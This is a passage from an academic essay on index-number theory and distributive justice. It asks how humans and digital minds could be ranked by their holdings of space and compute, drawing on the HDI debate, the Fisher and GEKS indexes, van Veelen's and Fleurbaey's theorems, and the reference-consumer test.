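Most index makers deal with units by converting every good to a unitless scale, often from 0 to 1, and averaging the results. A common method subtracts the smallest observed amount and divides by the range, which is the difference between the largest and smallest amounts. The result doesn't depend on the choice of units, but it does depend on the range, which now affects how much each unit of a good counts. Each petaFLOP/s of compute counts for a twentieth of the scale if the observed amounts run from 0 to 20 petaFLOP/s, but for a hundredth if they run from 0 to 100.

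Suppose living space in a society runs from 0 to 100 square metres and compute from 0 to 20 petaFLOP/s. A scores 0.4 for space and 0.1 for compute, an average of 0.25. B scores 0.1 and 1, an average of 0.55. Then a third mind arrives with 100 petaFLOP/s. A's average falls to 0.21 and B's to 0.15, so A is now ahead, although neither bundle has changed.

When the method compares only two minds and each leads in one good, they always tie. Each mind has the maximum of one good and the minimum of the other, so both average 0.5. The human with (8, 1) and the digital mind with (1, 8) tie, but so would minds with (8, 1) and (7.9, 1,000).

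Fixed reference values would stop new arrivals from changing the ranking. Welsch points out that choosing these values is "never free of arbitrariness", and lists environmental indices that largely unsystematically combine different rescaling methods with different kinds of mean. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Böhringer and Jochem (2006) surveyed the sustainability indices used in policy and concluded that they fail fundamental scientific requirements.

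Dividing each amount by the total supply seems fairer, since it measures what proportion of each good a mind has, but it makes the weight of each good depend on its supply. In a society with 1,000 square metres and 100 petaFLOP/s, adding the proportions puts B ahead, 0.21 to 0.06. If new data centres raise the supply of compute to 1,000 petaFLOP/s and A and B keep what they had, A is ahead, 0.042 to 0.030. The proportions can therefore mislead as a measure of who has more. For example, if digital minds held all the compute, a tenfold increase in it would not change their combined score. There may still be good reasons to count scarce goods for more, and some methods of division use shares of supply without an index.

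Dividing all amounts of a good by a constant only changes its unit, so it doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean. Subtracting a constant can change the ranking because it moves the zero point. Suppose an official decides that only space beyond 9 square metres should count, since a human needs that much to live decently. A then has 31 units of space and B has 1, and the equal-weight geometric means are 7.9 for A and 4.5 for B, whereas B was ahead before the subtraction. The index fails the source test because the official, despite setting no weight, has taken a reference point from the human body.

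An index maker could also ignore amounts and count the goods in which each bundle leads. Munda and Nardo argue that weights can represent importance only in procedures like this, which compare bundles in pairs as a majority vote compares candidates. Since these procedures ignore how far ahead a bundle is, the earlier argument about dictatorship by one good applies to them. Majority voting avoids the dictatorship but can produce a cycle. Welsch shows this with pollution figures, which could equally be holdings of three goods: (2, 6, 3), (4, 4, 4) and (1, 5, 5). The second bundle beats the first in two of the three goods, the third beats the second in two, and the first beats the third in two.

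### Equal weights and the length of the list

The effect of equal weights also depends on how the goods are divided. If the list contains space, food, compute and storage, the two digital goods have half the total weight. If an engineer splits compute into processing and memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between memory and processors), the digital goods have three-fifths. The engineer might make this split without trying to favour anyone, since compute is a bundle of different goods.

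Suppose, after rescaling, a human scores 0.8 for each of space and food and 0.2 for each digital good, and a digital mind has the opposite scores. If the list includes two digital goods, both average 0.5. Adding a third raises the digital mind's average to 0.56 and lowers the human's to 0.44. With the geometric mean, the tie also becomes a lead for the digital mind, 0.46 to 0.35. Humans could restore the tie by splitting food into calories and protein, and the two sides could go on lengthening the list indefinitely.

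Grouping the goods under headings and giving each heading a fixed weight would prevent this, but the result would then depend on the headings as much as it did on the list. If the headings were "goods for bodies" and "goods for computing", with equal weights, the goods each kind of mind mostly uses would get half the total weight. If they were "housing", "food" and "computing", again with equal weights, the digital mind's goods would get only a third. Choosing between these headings means deciding how much the needs of each kind of mind should count.

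### The Human Development Index

The best-known dispute over an index formula concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UNDP has published since 1990. It combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per head. The UNDP scales each component from 0 to 1 between fixed bounds, and uses the logarithm of income so that an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. The index was originally the arithmetic mean of the three components. In 2010 the UNDP switched to the geometric mean, so that a strong result in one component could no longer fully make up for a weak one in another. In its report, quoted by Anand, the UNDP said one advantage of the new method was that it "captures how well rounded a country's performance is".

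Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research group on development, calculated the trade-off rates in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). A year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of income per person in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries, so an extra $0.52 per person in Zimbabwe would more than make up for a one-year fall in life expectancy. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. According to Aid Watch's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), critics had already complained about a ratio of 70 to 1 in the old index.

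The low figure for Zimbabwe follows from the formula. Under the geometric mean, the extra income that offsets the loss of one year of life expectancy is about *Y* × ln(*Y*/*Y*₀) / (*L* − *L*₀), where *Y* is income per head, *L* is life expectancy, and *Y*₀ and *L*₀ are their lower bounds. Zimbabwe's income was $176 and the lower bound was $163, so ln(*Y*/*Y*₀) was only about 0.08. Under the old formula with the same bounds, a year would have been worth about a tenth of income per head in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe. Ravallion also found that most of the drop in the value of a year in poorer countries came from the new mean, not the new bounds.

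Anand objects to the same feature for a different reason. An extra year of life added the same amount to the index in every country under the old formula, but under the new one it adds less where people are poorer or have less schooling. He thinks this goes against the purpose of measuring human development. He cites a calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country on the list. He recommends returning to the arithmetic mean. The bounds would still affect the index, because his suggested range for life expectancy, 40 to 90 years, would make each year count for a fifth more than the original range of 25 to 85 did.

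The geometric mean would treat a digital mind with little living space much as the HDI treats Zimbabwe. With equal weights, going from 8 to 9 units of compute adds 0.17 to the digital mind's score if it has 1 unit of space, but 0.34 if it has 4. Under the digital mind's own formula, the extra compute is worth the same in both cases.

In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the new formula. He replied that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and not welfare or the value of a life. In his view, the large differences in trade-off rates show only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries. He added that the change had little effect on Africa's relative position. Africa's average HDI was 62.3 percent of the world average under the new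 formula and would have been 64.1 percent under the old one.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that every composite index has trade-off rates, whatever its makers say it measures. The UNDP had changed the formula because the old rates were unsuitable, so it couldn't dismiss questions about the new ones. He also pointed out that the weight on life expectancy itself had fallen, so the explanation about income was incomplete. Ravallion's answer seems right. If an index measures capabilities, its trade-off rates are claims about how much each component contributes to them, and those claims need evidence. An index of capabilities for humans and digital minds would need separate evidence for each kind, since the same processor adds very different capabilities to each.

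Ravallion preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also lacks perfect substitution but has less extreme trade-off rates. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, later published in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-off rates but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. An index can therefore look reasonable judged by its trade-off rates but not by its rankings, or the reverse.

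### How far rankings move

The old and new HDI formulas put countries in nearly the same order, probably because people in rich countries also tend to live longer and get more schooling. One country is therefore often ahead of another on every component, and either formula ranks it higher. Rankings change more with the formula when the components don't rise and fall together.

Stevens et al. (2023), in *Composite environmental indices*, compared ten indices that rank countries by the state of their environment. With ranks scaled from 0 to 100, a country's positions in the 2018 editions of the Environmental Performance Index and the ecological footprint differed by 45 points on average. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the indices include. Some include access to clean drinking water, sanitation or income per head, on which rich countries do well, while others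 cover only the natural environment. Rankings from the two groups were unrelated or negatively correlated.

The weights in an index can matter as much as its list of goods. Stevens et al. report a 2022 analysis by Pinar, which kept the indicators of the Environmental Performance Index and changed only their weights. With alternative weights, 67 countries would have moved at least 30 places in the ranking, and 37 of them at least 50. Humans and digital minds would probably be harder to rank than countries in the HDI, because the minds with the most living space would tend to have the least compute.

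## Prices as weights in economic index numbers

Countries consume thousands of different goods, yet economists regularly compare how much each country consumes in total. They weight each good by its price, so if a unit of living space costs nine times as much as a unit of compute, it counts nine times as much.

Prices make sensible weights when people can choose how much of each good to buy. Suppose a buyer would give up ten units of compute for one more unit of space, but space costs only nine times as much as compute. The buyer gains by moving spending from compute to space until their trade-off rate equals the price ratio. We can therefore infer the trade-off rate of anyone who buys both goods from the prices, without a survey. Prices also pass the unit test, because the price per unit changes with the size of the unit.

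But prices differ between countries, so whoever compares two countries has to decide whose prices to use.

### The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indexes

Suppose two parties, 1 and 2, face prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ and hold the bundles *q*₁ and *q*₂. If *p* · *q* stands for the cost of bundle *q* at prices *p*, the best-known indexes of how much party 2 has compared with party 1 are:

- Laspeyres: (*p*₁ · *q*₂) / (*p*₁ · *q*₁), which values both bundles at party 1's prices
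- Paasche: (*p*₂ · *q*₂) / (*p*₂ · *q*₁), which values both bundles at party 2's prices
- Fisher: the square root of Laspeyres × Paasche

Irving Fisher recommended the geometric mean of two index formulas, named after the nineteenth-century German economists Étienne Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche. *Aggregation Methods in International Comparisons* (Balk, 2001) derives the price version of Fisher's index by requiring it to differ from the Laspeyres and Paasche results by the same factor. *Axiomatic and Economic Approaches to International Comparisons* (Diewert, 1999) reports that by the late 1990s economists largely agreed that Fisher's formula was probably the best for comparing two parties.

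Suppose two humans have the same tastes. A city dweller pays 4 for a unit of space and 1 for a unit of compute, while a villager with poor connections pays 1 for space and 4 for compute. Each has 16 to spend and spends half of it on each good, so the city dweller buys 2 units of space and 8 of compute, and the villager buys 8 of space and 2 of compute. At city prices the villager's bundle would cost 34, so the villager seems to have 2.13 times as much as the city dweller. At village prices the city dweller's bundle would cost 34, so the villager seems to have only 0.47 times as much. Fisher's index is exactly 1.

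### The Konüs index and homothetic tastes

The Russian economist A. A. Konüs connected such comparisons to preferences in 1924. His cost-of-living index compares the sums of money that one consumer would need at two sets of prices to reach the same standard of living:

*P* = *C*(*u*, *p*₂) / *C*(*u*, *p*₁)

Here *C*(*u*, *p*) is the least money the consumer needs to reach the standard of living *u* at prices *p*, and the consumer's own preferences define these standards. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) describes the result as a family of indexes, because each standard of living can give a different answer.

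*How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity* (Oulton, 2009) illustrates with food prices how the same price change can raise the cost of living by different amounts at different standards of living. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel studied working-class households that spent about 60 percent of their budgets on food. If food prices rose 20 percent, such a household would need close to 12 percent more money to live as well as before. A modern British household that spends 15 percent of its budget on food would need at most 3 percent more.

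The standard of living makes no difference if tastes are homothetic, which means that the share of spending a consumer gives each good depends on prices but not on wealth. Konüs and Byushgens proved this in 1926. *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (Samuelson and Swamy, 1974) is the usual source for the general condition. A comparison of two parties is independent of the base (the party or standard of living used as the point of comparison) only if the parties share the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic.

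When the condition holds, the true measure of how much more one party has is the ratio of the two bundles' utilities, on a scale where doubling a bundle doubles its utility. This ratio can't be lower than the Paasche index or higher than the Laspeyres index. Diewert shows that Fisher's index equals it exactly for a family of preferences, one of which is to value bundles by the equal-weight geometric mean of two goods. The city dweller and the villager could value bundles this way, because a consumer who does always spends half the budget on each good. Both bundles have a geometric mean of 4, so Fisher's index correctly rates the two humans as equal.

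Real tastes aren't homothetic, since richer households almost everywhere spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. Wu (2025), in *International Comparisons*, quotes the economists Angus Deaton and Alan Heston, who wrote that more than 150 years of research on demand had falsified the assumption that all countries have identical homothetic tastes. They accepted that methods that drop this assumption have no clear basis in welfare, but did "not know how to do better".

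### The two-mind example at each mind's prices

Nobody buys anything in the two-mind example, but each mind's trade-off rates can serve as its prices, because a mind that could trade at exactly those rates would have no reason to change its bundle. The human's prices for space and compute are (9, 1), and the digital mind's are (1, 9).

| | Villager compared with city dweller | Digital mind compared with human |
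|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (prices of the city dweller or the human) | 34/16 = 2.13 | 17/73 = 0.23 |
| Paasche (prices of the villager or the digital mind) | 16/34 = 0.47 | 73/17 = 4.29 |
| Fisher | 1 | 1 |

The villager and the city dweller each look richer at the other's prices. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who described it in a 1947 paper on Soviet industrial output. People buy more of whatever is cheap where they live. Those goods tend to cost relatively more elsewhere, so the bundle looks large at somebody else's prices. The effect can be large. *Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective* reports that US machinery output grew more than fifteenfold between 1899 and 1939 at 1899 prices, but only doubled at 1939 prices.

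The effect is also very regular. The International Comparison Program (ICP) collects prices and spending from countries around the world. According to *Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, the Paasche index in the ICP results is smaller than the Laspeyres index for every pair of countries. The World Bank's *Calculating and publishing additive ICP results* treats the effect as a bias that overvalues a country's output when its price structure differs from that of the base prices.

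The effect is reversed for the human and the digital mind, and the Paasche index is about 18 times the Laspeyres index. Each mind looks poorer at the other's prices because it holds mostly the good that it values highly and the other hardly values. The villager has a lot of space because it is cheap in the village, and the city dweller would also choose a lot of space at village prices, whereas the human has it out of need and the digital mind would decline it at almost any price.

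For the two humans, the true ratio lies between 0.47 and 2.13, and Fisher's index estimates it. For the human and the digital mind, shared homothetic tastes would require a ratio of at least 4.29 and at most 0.23, which no number can satisfy. Fisher's index of 1 for this pair doesn't estimate anything, because it averages two incompatible results. In one, the digital mind has less than a quarter of what the human has, and in the other it has more than four times as much.

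Fisher's index has some claim to be a fair compromise, since it takes one set of prices from each mind and so passes the source test. Multiplying all of one mind's prices by ten doesn't change it either, whereas the same change put the human last when we averaged the two minds' weights. But the index fails the own-preference test. Replacing the human's (8, 1) with (5, 5), which the human likes less, raises the index of the human's amount relative to the digital mind's from 1 to 1.42. Half of the formula values the human's bundle at the digital mind's prices, which make the extra compute worth far more than the lost space.

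The Konüs index also depends on whose preferences are used. Space is nine times cheaper at the digital mind's prices than at the human's, so a human facing those prices would buy only space and would need a ninth of the money to live equally well. Compute is nine times more expensive at the digital mind's prices, so a digital mind would need nine times as much money there as at the human's prices. The index is therefore 1/9 with the human's preferences and 9 with the digital mind's. Both sets of preferences are homothetic, because each formula doubles when the bundle doubles, but they fail Samuelson and Swamy's condition because it also requires shared tastes.

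### Van Veelen's theorem

Fisher's index can also give inconsistent results when a third mind is added. Suppose a robot values space and compute equally, so its prices are (1, 1), and holds the bundle (7, 4). By Fisher's index, the robot has 1.06 times as much as the human but 0.85 times as much as the digital mind. By the same index, the human and the digital mind have equal amounts, so the three comparisons can't all be right.

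Balk argues that better formulas can't avoid such inconsistencies. Statisticians usually want a comparison of two countries to depend only on those countries' own prices and quantities. Balk quotes L. Drechsler, who wrote in 1973 that everybody would think it wrong to compare the Netherlands with Belgium at Indian prices. Statisticians also want comparisons to be consistent, so that multiplying the ratio of country 2 to country 1 by the ratio of country 3 to country 2 gives the ratio of country 3 to country 1. Together, these requirements mean that every comparison is a ratio of two scores, where each country's score, *g*(*p*, *q*), depends only on its own prices and quantities. But two countries with identical bundles should come out equal, whatever prices they face. Their scores must then be equal, so prices can't affect the scores.

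A more general theorem by van Veelen (2002), in *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes*, is about who ranks above whom and ignores the size of the difference. It has four conditions:

1. Continuity: if one party ranks above another, it still does after a small enough change in prices or amounts.
2. Dependence on prices: prices affect the ranking in at least some cases.
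3. Dominance: a party with more of every good ranks higher.
4. Independence: the ranking of two parties doesn't depend on anyone else's prices or bundle.

No method meets all four conditions if there are at least two goods and three parties. The proof shows that prices can't matter in any method that meets continuity, dominance and independence.

1. By independence, the ranking of any two parties depends only on their own prices and bundles.
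2. Two parties with the same prices and the same bundle must tie. If one of them ranked lower, we could add a little of every good to its bundle without changing the ranking, by continuity. It would then rank lower despite having more of everything, which dominance forbids.
3. With a third party available for comparison, this implies that the method applies one rule to every pair. The rule orders all combinations of prices and bundle consistently, and because it is continuous, we can write it as a score *g*(*p*, *q*).
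4. Now suppose two parties hold the same bundle but one has a lower score because of its prices. Add a little of every good to that party's bundle. By continuity its score is still lower, although it now has more of everything, so dominance fails again.
5. The score must therefore be the same at all prices, which violates dependence on prices.

With only two parties, the independence condition has no effect because there is no third party, and Fisher's index meets the other three conditions. Economists have developed many methods for larger groups. Diewert's 1999 paper applied a list of tests to ten of them, and none passed every test. By van Veelen's theorem, every method for larger groups must break at least one of the four conditions.

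| Method | Source of the weights | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Spending converted at exchange rates | Each party's own prices | Dominance |
| One party's prices for everyone | The chosen party | Independence |
| Geary–Khamis | Average prices, weighted by the amounts each party buys | Independence |
| GEKS | Fisher comparisons, averaged over every possible go-between | Independence and dominance |
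| Fixed weights | Whoever sets them | Dependence on prices |

The exchange-rate method is the ordinary way of comparing countries' output in dollars. It can rank a country below another that has less of every good, if the first country's prices are low enough. Using one party's prices for everyone preserves dominance (a party with more of every good ranks higher), but the ranking of any two other parties then depends on a third party's prices. This approach also fails the source test. Diewert notes that countries usually find it politically unacceptable for a single country to have such a special role, and that international agencies regard equal treatment as vital.

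The ICP's current figures use GEKS, a method named after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. It compares two parties directly and through every other party in turn, then takes the geometric mean of the results. This makes the comparisons consistent, but each one depends on which other parties are included. In the two-mind example, GEKS gives the same tie as Fisher's index. When the robot is added, the digital mind comes out with 1.08 times as much as the human, although their bundles and preferences haven't changed.

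The Geary–Khamis method, which the ICP used before 1990, values all bundles at one set of average prices. Each party's prices count in proportion to the amounts it buys. With one human and one digital mind, the average prices of space and compute are equal and the two minds tie. With nine digital minds for every human, the average price of a unit of space falls to 0.22 units of compute, and each human has about a third as much as each digital mind. Copying digital minds therefore changes the result, as it did when we averaged the minds' weights. If the aim is to help whoever has least, humans could benefit from the copying.

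Fixed weights avoid these defects, since they keep dominance and no newcomer can reverse the ranking of two minds. Once we give up dependence on prices, any continuous rule that gives more credit for more of every good, such as the weighted geometric means from Ebert and Welsch's theorem, meets the remaining conditions. But van Veelen introduced the condition on prices because amounts alone don't provide weights. Without it, he points out, anybody's guess at the weights would do, even one that counts a car for no more than a tyre. We can't use his theorem to choose between a human's guess and a digital mind's.

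We may be able to avoid the impossibility result if we don't require a method to work for every conceivable combination of prices and bundles. In 1997 the economists Steve Dowrick and John Quiggin constructed an index for many countries that extends Fisher's and keeps several of its desirable properties. *Multilateral Indices* (Quiggin and van Veelen, 2007) examines why their result seems to conflict with the impossibility theorem. One important difference is that the theorem allows any bundle to occur at any prices, while Dowrick and Quiggin's index relies on choices that a single homothetic set of preferences could explain. Whether such preferences exist depends on the data.

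### The test for a reference consumer

A reference consumer is a single set of preferences that could explain the choices of several different populations. *Testing for a Reference Consumer in International Comparisons of Living Standards* (Crawford and Neary, 2008) suggests testing whether one exists before comparing countries' living standards. The test doesn't assume a particular formula for those preferences or require them to be homothetic.

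The test infers preferences from choices. If a country could have bought another country's bundle for less than it spent, a consumer making that choice must prefer the country's own bundle. If the second country could also have bought the first one's bundle for less than it spent, no single consumer could have made both choices, because each bundle would have to be better than the other. Longer chains can also produce a contradiction, for example when A could afford B's bundle, B could afford C's, and C could afford A's. The only exception is a chain in which every bundle costs exactly as much as the one actually bought, since the consumer could be indifferent between them. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if the data contain no such contradiction, ordinary preferences exist that explain all the choices.

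The city dweller and the villager pass, because neither could afford the other's bundle. Each has 16 to spend and would need 34.

Wu applied the test to the ICP's data for 2017. After leaving out government spending, investment and trade, he had prices and consumption per person for 173 countries and 114 categories of goods. He represented each country as a point in a network, calculated the Laspeyres index for every pair, and searched for chains of affordable bundles that led back to their starting point. One reference consumer could explain the choices of 172 countries, which together had more than 99 percent of the sample's output and population. The exception was Montenegro, whose data conflicted only with Slovakia's. Wu measured the conflict by how much a trader could earn from exploiting it, which was 1.34 percent of the two countries' spending.

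Wu then used the reference consumer to check existing indexes. The data don't fully determine the reference consumer's preferences, but they set lower and upper bounds on the true cost-of-living index for each pair of countries. Wu calls the error that can take an index outside these bounds taste bias. Fisher's index was outside for 2.8 percent of pairs, GEKS for 4.9 percent and Geary–Khamis for 11.9 percent. When an index fell outside, it was on average only about 3 to 5 percent beyond the nearest bound, and it usually overstated prices and understated real incomes. For Japan, for example, GEKS put the price level at 117 yen to the dollar, above the upper bound of 107.

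The assumption of homothetic tastes fit the data less well. Wu found a group of 103 countries, with 84 percent of output, that was consistent with one homothetic consumer, though he didn't search for the largest possible group. About a fifth of the Fisher and GEKS comparisons then fell outside the bounds.

These results support comparisons between countries, but the test is fairly easy to pass. A rich country can often afford a poor country's bundle when the poor country can't afford the rich one's, and then their choices can't contradict each other. In an earlier study by Dowrick and Quiggin, a homothetic consumer fitted all 17 countries, but Oulton suspects that the countries had similar incomes and that the test had little power to detect differences in taste. Wu's bounds are also wide. For the United States and China, they allow any price level between 1.28 and 4.39 yuan to the dollar,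 so an index could be quite inaccurate and still fall within them. The midpoint of the permitted range is typically about a fifth below the GEKS figure, a much bigger gap than the average taste bias. Wu also warns that the existence of a reference consumer shows only that we can treat countries' choices as if they had identical preferences, not that they do.

### Why the two minds fail the test

The human and the digital mind fail even this undemanding test. At the human's prices, the human's bundle costs 73 and the digital mind's would have cost 17, so a consumer who chose the human's bundle must prefer (8, 1) to (1, 8). At the digital mind's prices, its own bundle costs 73 and the human's would have cost 17, so a consumer who chose the digital mind's bundle must prefer (1, 8) to (8, 1). No single set of preferences, homothetic or not, can explain both choices.

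The contradiction is also far larger than Montenegro's. A trader could buy (1, 8) at the human's prices for 17 and sell it to the digital mind for 73, then buy (8, 1) at the digital mind's prices for 17 and sell it to the human for 73. The profit would be 112, or 77 percent of the two minds' total spending of 146, compared with 1.34 percent for Montenegro and Slovakia. This would be a sign of confusion if one consumer had made both choices, but because two minds made them, it only shows how much they could gain by trading with each other.

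Prices seem to work as weights among humans because much of the difference between countries' bundles comes from differences in prices and incomes, and a single consumer could respond to those differences in the same way. The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes then give different estimates of how well off each bundle would make that consumer, and an average of the two is reasonable. This common standard comes from the similarity of human needs, not from the formulas, which give a number whether or not that similarity exists. *International Comparison of Real National Incomes*, an older paper, quotes the argument that if wants are not constant, asking whether a consumer is better off "loses all economic meaning", and concedes that in strict logic nobody can disagree.

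The similarity may not extend to every human either. Wu's data are national averages, in which unusual needs mostly cancel out or disappear. Arrow's haemophiliac and a healthy neighbour could contradict each other just as the two minds do, even if their countries pass the test easily. Passing shows only that the average inhabitants of different countries are alike enough for a price-based comparison, not that any two people are.

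Passing the test would not always show that humans and digital minds were alike, either. If all minds bought in one market at the same prices, they would always pass. One mind could afford another's bundle only if that bundle cost no more than its own, so a chain of affordable bundles could return to its start only if all of them cost the same. A reference consumer who valued every bundle at its market cost would explain every purchase, without resembling any human or digital mind in the market.

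The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indexes would then all agree, since there would be only one set of prices. But those prices would depend on who had money to spend. If digital minds had most of the money, they would bid up the price of compute, and a bundle with a lot of compute would count as a large share. An auction in which every mind starts with an equal budget would remove the influence of wealth on prices, but a more numerous kind of mind would still have more influence on them.

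## The conflict between having more of everything and respecting preferences

Dominance, which means having more of everything, seems to show who has the larger share without any need to weight the resources. Rawls used it to identify the better-off, and Amartya Sen built a method of comparison on it. Dominance works as long as everyone ranks bundles the same way. But if two minds disagree about even one pair of bundles, it can contradict the own-preference principle, which holds that a mind is better off with the bundle it prefers.

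### Sen's intersection approach

In his Tanner Lectures on the standard of living, Sen uses the same wider form of dominance as Wolff, under which one life ranks above another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any. He calls the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering". It is partial because it leaves many pairs of lives unranked.

Sen's intersection approach goes further. It keeps only the rankings that hold under every set of weights we might reasonably accept. Suppose the acceptable weights for space and compute range from the human's 9:1 to the digital mind's 1:9. The bundle (12, 4) then ranks above (2, 5), despite containing less compute, because it scores higher under the human's weights (112 to 23), the digital mind's (48 to 47), and all those in between. The bundles (8, 1) and (1, 8) stay unranked. The approach can rank more pairs when the range of acceptable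 weights is narrower. Sen wrote in 1992, in a passage Fleurbaey quotes, that the approach "can indeed take us quite a distance".

The partial ordering that Allan Gibbard put in place of Rawls's index, in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, compares people's prospects for opportunities.

### A ranking that runs in a circle

In the two-mind example, dominance and the own-preference principle together give these rankings:

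1. The human with (2, 9) is better off than the digital mind with (1, 8), because the human has more of both goods.
2. The digital mind is better off with (1, 8) than with (9, 2), because it values the first bundle at 73 and the second at 27.
3. The digital mind with (9, 2) is better off than the human with (8, 1), because it has more of both goods.
4. The human is better off with (8, 1) than with (2, 9), again by 73 to 27.

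The human with (2, 9) therefore comes out better off than the human with (2, 9), which is impossible. Steps 2 and 4 each compare two values for the same mind, so the circle doesn't depend on how we scale one mind's values against the other's.

Steps 1 and 3 look plausible only if we ignore what the goods are for. In step 1, the human has mostly compute, which it values little. It would gladly trade its bundle for (8, 1), which the digital mind would consider far worse than its own (1, 8). Fleurbaey explains that the conflict arises because the mind with more of everything may be far from its ideal mix of goods, while the mind with less is close to its own.

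The circle also works when the human's lead in step 1 is larger. The human could have (6, 13), five more units of each good than the digital mind, and would still prefer (8, 1), by 73 to 67. Replacing (9, 2) with (13, 6) then completes the circle. With these bundles, it works for any lead below 5.6 units of each good.

If two humans differ only slightly, with one valuing bundles at 1.1 × space + compute and the other at space + 1.1 × compute, the same circle arises only for leads below a third of a unit. Dominance among similar people is therefore suspect mainly when the lead is narrow, while between unlike minds it can be misleading even when the lead is large.

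Even the magnate with (20, 20), whom dominance seemed to rule out as a candidate for the worst-off position, can be part of a circle. Suppose the magnate is human. By dominance, the magnate is better off than the digital mind with (1, 8). The digital mind prefers (1, 8) to (23, 5), by 73 to 68. With (23, 5), it would be better off than a human with (22, 4), again by dominance. And the magnate prefers (22, 4) to (20, 20), by 202 to 200. Of these four steps, the comparison between (23, 5) and (22, 4) is the easiest to doubt. The magnate is very probably better off than the digital mind, but the reason can't be a general rule that whoever has more of everything is better off.

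### Fleurbaey's theorem

Fleurbaey proved that the conflict is general. He assumed that everyone wants more of every good, that tiny changes in a bundle never cause jumps in how much someone likes it, and that preferences are convex, which roughly means that people don't prefer extremes to mixtures. Under these assumptions, dominance and the own-preference principle can both hold everywhere only if all holders rank all bundles the same way.

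The proof uses the same circle. Suppose one mind prefers bundle A to bundle B, and another prefers B to A. Add a little of every good to each bundle to make A⁺ and B⁺, so little that neither mind changes its preference. Then:

1. The first mind with B⁺ is better off than the second with B, by dominance.
2. The second mind is better off with B than with A⁺, by its own preference.
3. The second mind with A⁺ is better off than the first with A, by dominance.
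4. The first mind is better off with A than with B⁺, by its own preference.

One disagreement about one pair of bundles is enough to create the conflict. Sen was right that people can agree that having more of everything is an improvement without agreeing on weights, but they agree only that it would be better for each of them. The human and the digital mind would each rather have (2, 9) than (1, 8), but it doesn't follow that a human with (2, 9) is better off than a digital mind with (1, 8).

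Dominance can make an index ignore preferences altogether, even though it looks neutral because it uses no weights. Suppose a human and a digital mind have identical bundles. If either gets slightly more of everything, dominance ranks that one higher. So if small changes in a bundle never make the index jump, the two must tie when their bundles are the same. The index then depends only on bundles, so it is perfectionist, which is one horn of Arneson's dilemma.

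Even the weaker claim that minds with identical bundles are equally well off conflicts with respect for preferences, as Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013) show in *Liberal Resourcism*. In the two-mind example, the human with (8, 1) would be as well off as the digital mind with (8, 1). The digital mind prefers (1, 8), so it would be better off with that bundle, and as well off as the human with (1, 8). But the human prefers (8, 1), so the ranking is again circular and places the human with (8, 1) above itself. Giving everyone the same bundle may still be fair, but we can't assume that it always makes everyone equally well off.

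### Weaker assumptions

Related results show that the conflict remains under various weaker versions of the two principles. Tungodden and Vallentyne weaken dominance so that having more of every good makes someone only at least as well off. They also allow a ranking to leave some pairs unranked, and they assume only that extra goods never make anyone worse off, not that everyone wants more of every good. The contradiction remains if small enough changes in a bundle never reverse a preference.

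Sen argued that Rawls's index runs into trouble partly because it ignores how citizens themselves rank bundles, and his intersection approach was meant to correct this. Brun and Tungodden (2004) show in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* that this approach also conflicts with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences. If all the acceptable weights are positive, a dominating bundle scores higher with every one of them, so the approach includes dominance and produces the same circle. Narrowing the range of weights doesn't help, since it only adds more rankings. Tungodden and Vallentyne reply to Sen's remark about how far the approach takes us by saying that it takes us too far.

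The conflict arises even without the own-preference principle. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, replace that principle with what they call minimal relativism, which requires only some respect for differences between individuals' evaluations or between the norms of their communities. Minimal relativism still conflicts with a weak form of dominance.

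*On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu 2008) gives a more general version. It considers anyone who ranks options by a few core attributes and lets the context decide when neither option is better on all of them. One of its examples, from Hare (2007), is a car buyer who cares about comfort and style. When one car is more comfortable and the other more stylish, the buyer gives comfort more weight if both are Mercedes and style more weight if both are Bentleys. If the buyer also always ranks a car higher when it is better in both respects, whatever its make, and small differences never cause abrupt changes in ranking, the rankings form a cycle.

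This result means the conflict would remain even if we distrusted the preferences of digital minds and asked experts to weight the goods by what each kind of mind needs. The experts would presumably give space more weight for a mind with a body and compute more weight for a mind on a server. Because the weights would still vary with the holder, dominance between holders would produce the same circle.

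Pattanaik and Xu also describe a shorter contradiction that doesn't need a circle. Suppose we think a human with (8, 1) is better off than a digital mind with (8, 1), because the human can make better use of the space. If small changes in resources never cause jumps in well-being, the human is still better off when the digital mind has (8.01, 1.01). But the digital mind now has more of both goods, so dominance implies that it is at least as well off as the human. On that assumption about small changes, anyone who accepts the first judgement has to reject dominance between unlike minds.

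### Transfers from rich to poor

The conflict also affects rules for redistribution. The Pigou–Dalton principle holds that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one makes a distribution better, or at least no worse, provided the giver doesn't end up poorer than the receiver. In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) extend this principle to bundles without using prices, partly because people often can't trade important goods such as health and education. In their version, the giver must have at least as much of every good as the receiver both before and after the transfer.

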